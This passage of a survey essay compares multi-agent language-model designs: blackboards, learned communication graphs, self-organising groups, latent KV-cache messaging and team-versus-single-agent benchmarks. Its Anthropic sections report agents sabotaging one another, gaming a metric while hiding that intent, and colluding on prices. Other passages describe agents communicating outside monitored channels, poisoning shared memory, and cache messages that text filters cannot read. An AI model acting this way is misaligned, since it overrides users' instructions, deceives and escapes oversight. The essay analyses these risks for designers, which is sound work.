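*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a program with a 1,011-word vocabulary that answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Speech is hard to process in a fixed order because one step often leaves a doubt that only a later step can settle. A listener may be unsure whether a speaker said "tell Bob rings" or "till Bob brings". Grammar could help, but a grammar program needs some words to start from.

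Hearsay-II divided the work among 13 programs called knowledge sources. One found likely syllables, for example, and another checked whether a run of words was grammatical. They shared a blackboard with several levels, from segments of sound up through syllables, words and word sequences to phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis about one stretch of the recording, with a start time, an end time and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. The system worked in a cycle:

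1. A knowledge source writes or changes a hypothesis.
2. A monitor program notices the change and looks for knowledge sources whose starting conditions it might meet. A new syllable, for instance, triggers the program that proposes words.
3. The possible next actions join a queue. A scheduler estimates how useful each would be, partly from the ratings on the board, and runs the best one.
4. The cycle repeats until the board holds a complete sentence with a high enough rating, or the system runs out of time or memory.

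No knowledge source called another. They interacted "anonymously via the blackboard", so researchers could add or replace one without rewriting the rest.

In one test, using the scheduler instead of running every triggered program in turn cut the share of utterances that the system failed to recognise word for word from 48% to 29%, and more than halved the time taken. But the scheduler relied on ratings, and those for single words were so unreliable that letting it choose among them did harm. The designers therefore processed the lower levels in a fixed order and let the scheduler choose what to run only from word sequences upwards.

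Hearsay-II also performed worse than HARPY, a simpler system built at the same university. HARPY compiled nearly all its knowledge in advance into one network of 15,000 nodes that covered every permitted sentence. On the same test data, HARPY misunderstood 5% of sentences, compared with 9% for Hearsay-II, and needed less computation. Erman and colleagues attribute some of the gap to HARPY's longer tuning. They also accept that a blackboard's flexibility is worthwhile only while nobody has a good fixed method for the task.

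### The same loop with language models

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, replace the knowledge sources with language-model agents and the scheduler with another language model, the control unit. For a question q, a group of agents G and a board B, each round runs as follows:

```
A_1, ..., A_j  =  ControlUnit(q, B, G)     choose agents
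for each chosen agent A_i:
    m_i  =  A_i(B)                         read the whole board, write a message
    B    =  B + m_i                        add the message to the board
```

Before the first round, a model creates a few expert agents to suit the question. They join five permanent agents: a planner, a critic that points out errors, a conflict-resolver that looks for contradictions, a cleaner that deletes useless messages, and a decider. The loop ends when the decider judges that the board supports an answer, or after four rounds. If there is still no decision, every agent answers and software picks the answer most similar to the others. The agents have no memory of their own, since the board holds everything they wrote.

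The control unit has less power than the coordinators described earlier. It chooses which agent contributes next but doesn't write briefs, and the agents decide what to post.

Han and Zhang tested the system, LbMAS, on six sets of knowledge, reasoning and maths questions, with each agent running one of two open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B. LbMAS averaged 81.7%, compared with 80.6% for ChatEval, a debate system, and 80.1% for Qwen alone, reasoning step by step. A majority vote averaged 60.6%, close to the 59.9% that Qwen scored without step-by-step reasoning, so the voters were probably answering without it too. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a blackboard beats a vote among agents that reason step by step, the kind of vote that has matched debate elsewhere.

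The token counts come from 500 competition maths problems. Three of the rivals, GPTSwarm, AFlow and MaAS, first use sample questions to search for a good arrangement of agents, which has its own cost:

| System | Score | Total tokens (millions) | Tokens spent on the search (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LbMAS | 72.6% | 4.7 | none |
| MaAS | 70.8% | 13.0 | 6.9 |
| ChatEval | 70.2% | 5.5 | none |
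| AFlow | 69.3% | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| GPTSwarm | 67.3% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| MultiPersona | 65.8% | 2.2 | none |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 60.4% | 8.3 | none |

LbMAS has the best score here and the second-lowest cost, but its saving over AFlow depends on the number of problems. AFlow runs its search once and then uses less than half as many tokens per problem as LbMAS, so at these rates it would become cheaper after roughly 3,000 problems.

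Qwen alone scored 76.4% on the same problems, higher than any system in the table. LbMAS scored 78.6% when every agent ran Qwen, but 58.4% when every agent ran Llama, which scored 62.2% alone. A board can evidently help a capable model a little, but it doesn't help a weaker one. A single agent can also read these exam questions in full, so they hardly test the claim that a board helps when nobody knows the workflow in advance.

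### A board over three rounds

The company that pays its suppliers could run on a board of this kind. Suppose it owes a supplier $1,900, and an email arrives that gives a new account number. Each entry has a type, an author and a note of what it rests on:

| Round | Entry | Type | Content | Author | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | Task | Pay the supplier $1,900 by Friday | Company software | Invoice |
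| 1 | 1 | Claim | The supplier's new account ends in 47 | Reader | Today's email |
| 2 | 2 | Proposal | Pay $1,900 to the account ending in 47 | Planner | Entries 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 3 | Record | The account on file ends in 12 | Reviewer | Supplier database |
| 3 | 4 | Decision | Hold entry 2 and ask an employee to phone the supplier | Reviewer | Entries 1 and 3 |

In round 1 the controller sees only the task and picks the Reader. In round 2 it picks the Planner to prepare the payment and the Reviewer to check the account. In round 3 the board contains two account numbers, so the controller picks the Reviewer again and leaves the Payer out.

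In a chain, the Payer might receive only the Planner's proposal, which looks ordinary. On the board, anyone can trace entry 2 to entry 1 and then to an email. Without the last two columns, entry 1 would contain only the statement that the supplier has a new account, and a later agent could easily mistake it for something the company already knew.

### Choosing agents or waiting for volunteers

A blackboard doesn't need a controller, because each agent can read it and decide whether it has anything to offer. Han and Zhang tried this by removing their control unit. Scores changed by about half a point or less on the three sets of questions they checked. The agents volunteered sensibly enough but far too often, which raised token use to between 2.9 and 4.5 times the original.

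Volunteering did better in the system that Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*. Their agents answer questions from a data lake, a large and loosely organised collection of files, without being told which files matter. Software divides the files into groups and gives each group to a file agent, which studies its files in advance. A main agent then posts a request, such as a description of the columns it needs, without addressing it to a particular agent. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together they located every file the question required.

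For comparison, Salemi and colleagues gave the same helpers to a coordinator that called them by name. These are the average scores on three benchmarks, with models from 2025:

| Model | Coordinator | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.6% | 31.4% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the volunteers' relative advantage was largest on astronomy questions, which drew on 1,556 files. The volunteers scored 18.0%, more than double the coordinator's 8.5%.

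The two experiments are consistent if volunteering helps when agents know things that the agent in charge doesn't. Han and Zhang's agents all see the same question and the same board, so a controller with a short description of each can choose among them about as well as they can themselves. In the other experiment, each file agent has looked inside files that the main agent hasn't seen. Smith's bidding protocol also drew on local knowledge, but it awarded a contract before any work began. The file agents that volunteer do the work without waiting for a contract, and the main agent ignores what it doesn't need.

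The volunteer system cost 1.8 times as much per question as the coordinator, though it took about as long because the helpers work in parallel. Some of its advantage may come from consulting more helpers, regardless of who chooses them. A coordinator that sent every request to every helper would have been a useful third system to compare.

### A board divided by type of entry

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARIADNE*, use a more structured board for programming contests, where a solution has to pass hidden tests within limits on time and memory. They divide it into four: a model of the problem, candidate strategies, tests and known failures, and repairs. Each of five agents has set places to read and write:

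| Agent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Problem model | Strategies |
| Coding | Problem model, strategies | A program, with a note of the strategy behind it |
| Testing | Problem model, tests | Tests |
| Scoring | Problem model, tests | Failures, repair hints |
| Repair | Tests and failures, repairs | Repairs |

A planner chooses the next step using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many approaches and puts more effort into those that have scored well. The blackboard persists between attempts, so an input that breaks one program can be used to test all the others.

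Wei and colleagues compared ARIADNE with three other multi-agent systems, using four models and four benchmarks. ARIADNE had the highest first-attempt success rate in all 16 combinations, averaging 29.7% against 17.7% for the next best system, CodeSim. On two real contests from 2025 with 26 problems in total, ARIADNE solved 7 problems at the first attempt and 14 within five attempts, compared with 3 and 10 for CodeSim.

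In the benchmark runs with GPT-4o, ARIADNE used 1.9 to 2.5 times as many tokens as CodeSim in total, and slightly more per solved problem. Its tree search explains part of its higher success rate. On one benchmark, replacing tree search with a greedy method that never backtracks cut the success rate from 41.3% to 34.7%. That is still far above CodeSim's 18.0%, so something else in the design helps a lot, perhaps the board, the extra testing or the repair agent. No experiment in the paper removes only the board.

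### Objections to a shared board

A board saves links but not necessarily reading. If k agents each write m tokens per round, and each reads the whole board at the start of every round, then over r rounds they read

k² × m × r(r − 1) / 2

tokens, not counting the task itself. Five agents writing 300 tokens each would read 45,000 over four rounds and 210,000 over eight. If a controller picks only two agents per round, the four-round figure drops to 7,200, which helps to explain why Han and Zhang's control unit saved so much.

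Deleting entries also keeps the board short. When Han and Zhang had the cleaner mark redundant messages instead of deleting them, scores fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points. But a cleaner can delete an objection that later turns out to matter, and whoever investigates a bad payment will want to see it. Software could hide deleted entries from the agents and keep them in a log. Divided boards like ARIADNE's also reduce reading, since no agent has to load the whole board.

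Old entries cause trouble when later work depends on them. If the Reader withdraws the claim about the new account, the Planner's proposal is still on the board. Hearsay-II dealt with this through explicit links. Erman and Lesser's *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving Using Many, Diverse, Cooperating Sources* explains that these links recorded which inferences led to which hypotheses and let competing partial solutions exist side by side. A change to one hypothesis could then be passed on to everything built on it. A board of plain messages has no such links unless the builder adds them, as in the "Based on" column above.

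Han and Zhang's conflict-resolver identifies agents whose messages contradict each other, and those agents discuss the contradiction in a private area before each posts a new message. This keeps the discussion out of the other agents' contexts, but it also prevents those agents from seeing it. Debating agents conform readily, so the new messages may agree only because one side gave way.

Private areas can also help keep agents independent. In the data lake system, helpers reply on a separate board that only the main agent can read, so that they don't influence one another. This restriction makes the system closer to a star than to a board open to all. Even Hearsay-II's knowledge sources kept most of their intermediate work in private data structures. When the designers tried to move that work onto the blackboard, the attempts either failed or slowed the system intolerably.

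The most serious objection is that one false entry can reach every agent in a single step. Researchers have tested this danger by poisoning agents' shared memory. Several agents may then repeat the entry in their own words, making it seem independently confirmed. Provenance fields help if the software fills them in, because an agent that writes its own "Based on" field can get it wrong or copy a false source from an email.

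Write permissions limit the damage further. In the payment example, the software could let the Reader post claims but block it from posting records or decisions. A stranger's email could then lead the Reader to post a false claim, but couldn't directly change the supplier's record. However, the other agents are still language models, and the label "claim" is only more text in their context, so the software can't make them doubt the claim.

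Locking an entry can also preserve a mistake. Wei and colleagues don't let any agent alter ARIADNE's problem model once it exists, to prevent "silent drift" in which later edits gradually distort the task. But if that model is wrong from the start, every agent works from the same mistake and none can correct it. They list a way to revise early interpretations as future work. A compromise would be to let any agent post an objection to a locked entry, but allow only a person or a separate check to replace it.

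Permissions also cover only the board the designer built. Agents that can write to any other shared location can start their own board there, as OpenAI's agents did during a test in 2026.

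## The case for structures that are learned or that agents form themselves

A designer usually decides before the agents start work whether they will debate, report to a coordinator or share a blackboard. Some researchers would rather have an optimiser, a program that searches for the best-scoring option, choose the communication graph for each task. Others would give capable agents somewhere to talk and let them work out roles and conventions as they go. People sometimes call both approaches self-organisation, but they pose different problems for anyone supervising the agents. A supervisor can read an optimiser's graph before any agent runs, but agents that organise themselves have no settled structure until they are working.

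### How to train a graph generator

Five agents have 20 possible one-way links. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2^20 possible graphs, or just over a million, which is too many to try by hand. The best graph also seems to depend on the question. *HyperAgent* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier optimisers settled on sparse graphs for simple multiple-choice questions but needed nearly complete ones for advanced reasoning.

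A graph generator is a neural network, much smaller than the language models it connects, that chooses the links. In a typical design, training repeats these steps over a set of practice questions:

1. The generator reads the question and a description of each agent's role, then gives every candidate link a probability.
2. Software draws a graph at random, using those probabilities.
3. The agents answer the question, sending messages only along the links in that graph.
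4. Software calculates a reward, R = S − λT. S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens in thousands, and λ is the penalty per thousand tokens.
5. Training software compares R with b, the average reward of recent runs. If R is higher, it makes that graph more likely next time, and if R is lower, less likely.

Suppose λ is 0.02 and b is 0.6. A graph that gets the right answer with 10,000 tokens scores 0.80, and one that gets it with 4,000 tokens scores 0.92. A graph that gets a wrong answer with 3,000 tokens scores −0.06. Training makes the first two graphs more likely, the second by a larger amount, and the third less likely.

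The reward is assigned to the whole graph, so a useless link in a successful graph gets credit too, and it takes many runs to separate the useful links from the rest. *Graph-GRPO* (2026) points out that almost any graph earns a reward on easy questions and almost none does on hard ones. To correct for this, it tries several graphs on the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average.

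### GPTSwarm, AgentPrune and their successors

GPTSwarm and AgentPrune, both from 2024, start from an existing graph. GPTSwarm begins with every agent linked to every other and learns which links to keep, while AgentPrune removes links to stay within a token budget (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*).

Newer systems build a graph from scratch for each question. *GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assembles ready-made groups of agents. GPT-4 first proposes a pool of groups, for example 16, each with its own roles and fixed internal links. A code-debugging group might run a code reviewer, a syntax checker and a logic validator in sequence. For each question, a generator adds one group at a time, selects which earlier groups should send their output to the new one, and determines when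 to stop.

GoAgent learns by imitation, without a token penalty. Software tries many graphs on 40 or 60 practice questions, discards those that fail and keeps the smallest of those that succeed. The generator then learns to reproduce these small graphs. On six sets of maths, coding and general-knowledge questions, with GPT-4o as the model, the average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
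| One agent | 80.8% |
| All-to-all graph | 82.2% |
| Tree | 83.4% |
| Vote over independent answers | 83.9% |
| Chain | 84.5% |
| Random graph | 85.3% |
| Debate | 87.5% |
| AgentPrune | 88.1% |
| ARG-Designer, which adds one agent at a time | 92.6% |
| GoAgent | 93.8% |

GoAgent also used about 17% fewer tokens than the best earlier system. When Chen and colleagues made it choose individual agents instead of groups, its average on three of the tests fell from 93.7% to 91.5%.

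GoAgent's lead over ARG-Designer may be fragile. *OFA-MAS* (2026), which describes a single generator for many fields, lists 153 test questions for MMLU, the general-knowledge test. GoAgent's reported scores are consistent with a set of that size. If it used one, its 1.96-point lead on MMLU amounts to three questions. A random graph also beat the chain, the tree and the all-to-all graph, so a large part of learned structures' advantage over hand-drawn ones may not require learning.

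*TopoDIM* (2026) presents a generator that chooses both where each link goes and what it is for. An agent can use a link to pass on its answer, to criticise another agent's answer so that the other agent revises it, or to hold a two-round debate. The reward combines success with a bonus for using a mixture of link types. Software then removes the links to which the generator gives the lowest confidence, and accuracy was highest when it removed 70% of the links. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, TopoDIM averaged 90.3% across six tests, compared with 89.0% for the best rival and 86.1% for a single agent. The reported token saving is 46%.

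The choice of links mattered in that experiment. On a set of programming problems, TopoDIM scored 87.3% with its learned links. With random links it scored 82.5%, only slightly more than the 81.6% a single agent scored.

Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical. They retested GPTSwarm, AgentPrune and three similar systems in 38 set-ups, giving all of them the same models, prompts and starting graphs. In their six-agent comparison, removing agents or links at random preserved much of the accuracy that the optimisers preserved when removing them at the same rate. Some apparent savings came from graphs that had collapsed or from agents that could no longer reach their tools. The result also depends on how tokens are counted, because a system can send less text along its links while lengthening the prompts that the user pays for. The tests used small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and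 larger models might need different graphs.

### Unfamiliar tasks

An optimiser is useful only if its choices still work on questions unlike those it practised on. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, So, Jang and Kim (2026) tuned teams on one of six fields and tested them on all six. These are some of the results for AgentDropout, a system that prunes links, with a 20-billion-parameter model:

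| Tuned on | Legal | Science | Maths | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 63.5% | 41.8% | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Science | 61.8% | 38.9% | 62.8% | 47.5% |
| Commonsense | 0.6% | 0.1% | 15.7% | 72.5% |
| All six fields | 60.2% | 41.1% | 64.4% | 75.3% |

The team tuned on law also did well in other fields, and even beat the science team at science. The commonsense team, tuned only on true-or-false questions, got almost nothing right in law, science or detective puzzles, though it scored 41.5% on questions that draw on several documents. In some failures, a team answered "True" to a multiple-choice question. Tuning on all six fields fixed this, but the same approach failed with another model, Qwen3-30B. With that model, the team tuned on all six fields scored 7.0% on maths, compared with 60.7% for a team tuned on maths.

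A further experiment tested the links and the roles separately. Using roles tuned for other fields lowered a team's performance by 13.0 points on average, while using links tuned for other fields lowered it by only 1.2. The drop from mismatched links was largest, at 5.4 points, on questions that require combining several documents. This fits the debate results, where communication added little when every agent could see the whole question.

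A team can also score well in a new field after its agents have stopped cooperating, which So and colleagues call "illusory coordination." The agents ignore their roles and one another's messages, but the team still gets the right answer because a single model could have solved the problem alone.

Other systems may transfer better. *ST-Bench* (2026) finds that GPTSwarm's workflows carry over to related scientific tasks. It also finds that AFlow, which searches for a workflow step by step, produces workflows that do better when tuned for each task separately. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (2026) proposes learning a good starting graph from many fields and adjusting it for each new one.

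### Letting the agents decide

Capable agents might adapt to unfamiliar work by discussing it, without an optimiser. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) is the largest test of this, with 25,000 tasks, eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The best arrangement fixed the order in which agents spoke but let each choose its own role. It beat a central coordinator by 14% and a fully autonomous group by 44%. Weaker models did better with a rigid structure. The result therefore supports letting strong models choose their roles within a fixed speaking order, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

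Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes how agents behave with less predefined structure. In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The copies started with no information about each other. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model.

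With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes one agent first locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised in notes, removed their hostile code and asked a human to intervene.

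Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to a tournament that the fastest version of the program would win. The Rust agent looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the codebase.

The tournament ended the fighting but left two of the three instructions unfulfilled. A user might want Go because the company's staff can maintain it, in which case speed is the wrong test. The agents' authority to rewrite a program did not include deciding whose instruction should count. Asking a human would have left that decision with the people concerned.

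### Larger groups

Anthropic also gave 45 agents identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter decided which were valid and new. Nobody assigned the agents roles, but they specialised in particular kinds of flaw and built their own tools.

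The group of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million. However, roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories the independent agents had to search, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within those directories. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of communication between agents from the benefit of choosing where to search. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, which is a reason to use both.

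Building a game is harder to split into separate jobs than finding flaws, and groups of 10 to 80 agents produced poor games every time, even after 12 hours of work. Anthropic told some groups to form their own teams, gave others a list of teams, and put the remaining groups under a "CEO" agent. The choice made little difference, so this result supports neither hierarchy nor self-organisation over the other. The model mattered more. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked in shared files and still had a high merge rate.

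Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. In another test, agents competing for a limited job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Groups also don't reliably use what their members know. Anthropic gave four agents shared facts that pointed to the wrong option and private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Making agents trust one another more would help here but would do harm when a source lies. In a test where one of four sources lied, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62% as the lies became more frequent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

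### Who replies to whom

Structure can appear even in an open discussion with no leader. *How Communication Modalities Shape Topology in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, examined 3,869 messages from 97 discussions under 12 conditions. It measured how unevenly replies were distributed using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A value of 0 means every agent receives the same number of replies, and a value near 1 means one agent receives almost all of them. For example, if five agents receive 2, 2, 2, 3 and 11 replies, the coefficient is 0.38.

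Groups of like-minded agents had a coefficient of 0.026, so their replies were spread almost evenly. Adding a single agent with a negative attitude raised it to 0.385, and the reply network became a star with one agent at its centre. Changing the randomness of the models' output had no significant effect.

The low coefficients here came from groups with nothing to disagree about, so they don't necessarily reflect democratic discussion. A high coefficient shows where attention went, but not who directed whom or whether the discussion reached a good answer. The exact values are uncertain because each condition had only about eight discussions. Still, a designer can't assume that a group will stay flat because it started that way.

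### Negotiated formats and internal states

Agents can also change the form of their messages. In Agora, a protocol proposed in 2024, agents begin in natural language. When two agents notice they often exchange the same kind of message, they agree on a format and write it down in a short document. Ordinary code can then handle the routine messages cheaply, and the agents return to natural language when a message doesn't fit the format.

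In the company that pays its suppliers, the Reader and a supplier's agent might agree that every invoice will list a payee, an amount and a due date. An employee can read the agreed format and check messages against it. But if the format has no field for how somebody confirmed a new account number, that information may never reach the Reviewer.

A more radical idea is for agents to communicate without text. As a language model reads, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token at each layer, and it uses this store, the KV cache, to generate the next token. Normally agent A turns its calculations into text, and agent B has to read that text and build a new cache. *KVMARK* (2026) describes an earlier system, LatentMAS, in which A passes its cache directly to B, and B continues as if it had done A's calculations itself.

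The method is simplest when both agents run the same model, because the numbers then have the same layout and meaning for both. *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments to that case. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists other methods, which send a blend of word representations, send the output of a single layer, or translate one model's cache for another.

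The claimed benefits are higher accuracy and lower overhead. *KVMARK* reports that LatentMAS consistently outperformed text-based communication on maths, commonsense and coding tests without extra training. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that sending selected internal states can substantially reduce the overhead of exchanging text.

The drawback is that nobody can read the messages. The log contains arrays of numbers, so a filter that searches text for suspicious instructions cannot check them. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark for detecting changes to a cache in transit, but an intact cache can still carry a mistaken or malicious idea. Some designs send text alongside the internal state, which *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes as a way to keep more control. The text helps an auditor only to the extent that it matches what the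 internal state led the receiver to do.

### Prediction and audit

A company can review a fixed diagram before it pays anybody, but a graph generator may produce a different diagram for each invoice, so the company has to trust the process that generates them. The training objective is a particular concern. If one supplier email in 1,000 is fraudulent, a set of 60 practice emails has a 94% chance of containing no fraud. In that case, the Reviewer would use tokens on every run and never change the outcome, so a generator trained to succeed with few tokens would learn to leave it out.

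Supporters can reply that software can make some links compulsory and forbid others. TopoDIM already sets the probability of any link that would create a loop to zero, and a builder could use the same technique to block a direct link from the Reader to the Payer. Zhang and colleagues also show how to enforce a graph with software that delivers messages only from senders the graph allows.

Saving each graph makes later investigation easier. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) uses a system's known topology to diagnose its failures. *ABSTRAL* (2026) keeps the design as a plain-language document that people can inspect, though its results come from single runs. Such records also need to include the agents' roles, because in the retest by Zhang and colleagues, GPTSwarm had reassigned roles in 13 of 38 set-ups without changing the number of agents or links.

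Self-organising agents are harder to predict, and theories about people may mislead. Classical models suggest that tight clusters protect cooperative behaviour. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) found that in some games, separate clusters instead strengthened whichever behaviour was already common, including harmful behaviour. The paper attributes the difference to the classical models' assumption that strategies spread by earning more than their rivals.

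A forum at least leaves a readable record, unless agents also communicate elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Even a complete record of messages can miss an agreement. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

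## Which structure performs best, and which stops errors from spreading

No structure performs best on every kind of task. In a large controlled comparison, teams with a coordinator did far better than a single agent at financial research, but every kind of team did far worse at planning that has to happen in a fixed order.

Hierarchical systems coped best with a faulty agent in one study, but in another they failed about 97% of the time when messages went wrong. These results may not conflict, because the studies introduced different faults and used "flat" and "hierarchical" for different designs.

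### Five structures on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five structures on tasks that require an agent to use tools over many steps. The revised version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one structure and one benchmark. The structures are:

- a single agent
- three independent agents, whose outputs software joins end to end without comparing them or taking a vote
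- a coordinator that directs three subagents for up to five rounds
- three equals that debate for three rounds, each reading all the others
- a hybrid, in which a coordinator directs subagents that can also message one another

This table shows how three of the team structures changed the single agent's average score:

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Independent agents | Coordinator | Equals |
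|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Terminal tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The largest relative gain was 80.8%, in financial research, where the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The largest relative loss was 70.0%, in planning, where the score fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average relative change across all the teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

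The planning benchmark shows how splitting up a task can make a team less efficient. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into a grid and crafts the wall. A single agent did this in three turns. In the team version, a coordinator assigned the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But the recipe takes one lookup and every agent can see the inventory, so only the crafting subagent had useful work to do.

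Financial questions split more easily into separate tasks. One subagent could read about regulation and news, another company filings, while a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to work through the same sources one at a time and covered less. Even the independent agents, which never exchanged a message, improved the score by 57%. Much of the team's advantage on this benchmark therefore probably came from covering more material.

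Teams also took more turns than a single agent, which averaged 7.2 turns of reasoning per task. Independent agents took 58% more, teams of equals 263% more, teams with a coordinator 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Kim and colleagues call this increase communication overhead, but it includes all the extra turns, so even independent agents, which never communicate, have an overhead of 58%.

Kim and colleagues fit a curve to these averages that predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, extrapolating from teams of up to four. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes agents trained on collective rewards, reports a similar trend. As its organisations grew, public communication rose faster than the number of agents, while code output rose more slowly.

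All the structures had the same tools and prompts, but they may not have had the same amount of computation. Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. They also report that a single agent achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token as a team with a coordinator, although their success rates were almost identical (46.6% and 46.3%). This is hard to reconcile with equal token use. If the teams used more tokens, the comparison favoured them, and it would overstate their gains and understate their losses.

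### When more agents stop helping

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent scores above about 45%. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. Leaving out the smaller terms, the part that matters here is

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when b = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Below that level the formula predicts that more agents help, and above it that they hurt.

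The idea is plausible, because a team has less to add when one agent already does well. The exact threshold is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 estimate were exactly right, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

There is also a problem with treating the 260 configurations as separate pieces of evidence, since they come from only six benchmarks and results on the same benchmark tend to resemble one another. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the 0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

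The paper still calls this ceiling on the benefit of teams its most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's score on its own kept a p-value of 0.004. But that term is positive, which means that teams do better on tasks where a single agent also does better. It is not evidence that extra agents do harm.

On the two software benchmarks, the 45% rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether any team would beat the single agent, but chance may explain some of this apparent further support. Each score came from only 20 tasks and typically had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. A single agent that scored 15% may have been unlucky, so the best of four teams could beat it by chance, while one that scored 75% may have been lucky and therefore hard for any team to match.

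The full formula has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler formula using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, which means the measures of how agents coordinate together add very little predictive power.

The full formula is better for choosing a structure. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, but those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so it may not be as accurate on new kinds of tasks.

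### Tests on newer models

The models in the main comparison date from 2025. Kim and colleagues also tested three later ones on web research:

| Model | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinator | Equals | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

A coordinator or a group of equals did best for each of the three models, although the formula had predicted the hybrid for all of them. The two models that did worst alone gained the most.

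Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 80% on software fixes when working alone, 80% in a team of equals and 75% in a team with a coordinator. On terminal tasks, it scored 60% alone, 55% with equals and 50% with a coordinator. This fits the idea that teams help most where a single agent struggles, although each software score again comes from only 20 tasks.

*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares a single agent with growing teams on terminal tasks, using newer models up to GPT-5.3-Codex. Each larger team has two more agents and two more feedback loops, so the design can't separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more checking.

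*AgentFugue* (2026) compares peers that share a hub with teams under a central planner. All the teams have the same tools and the same budget per agent, so the comparison is fair. But a team can use more in total than a single agent with the same per-agent budget.

The largest experiments may have no single-agent comparison. *Avalon-M1* describes one such run at a frontier laboratory, in which researchers moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups but never tried a single agent. Anthropic's game-building experiment compared structures using 2026 models, and putting a "CEO" in charge made little difference.

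### Two ways to measure error

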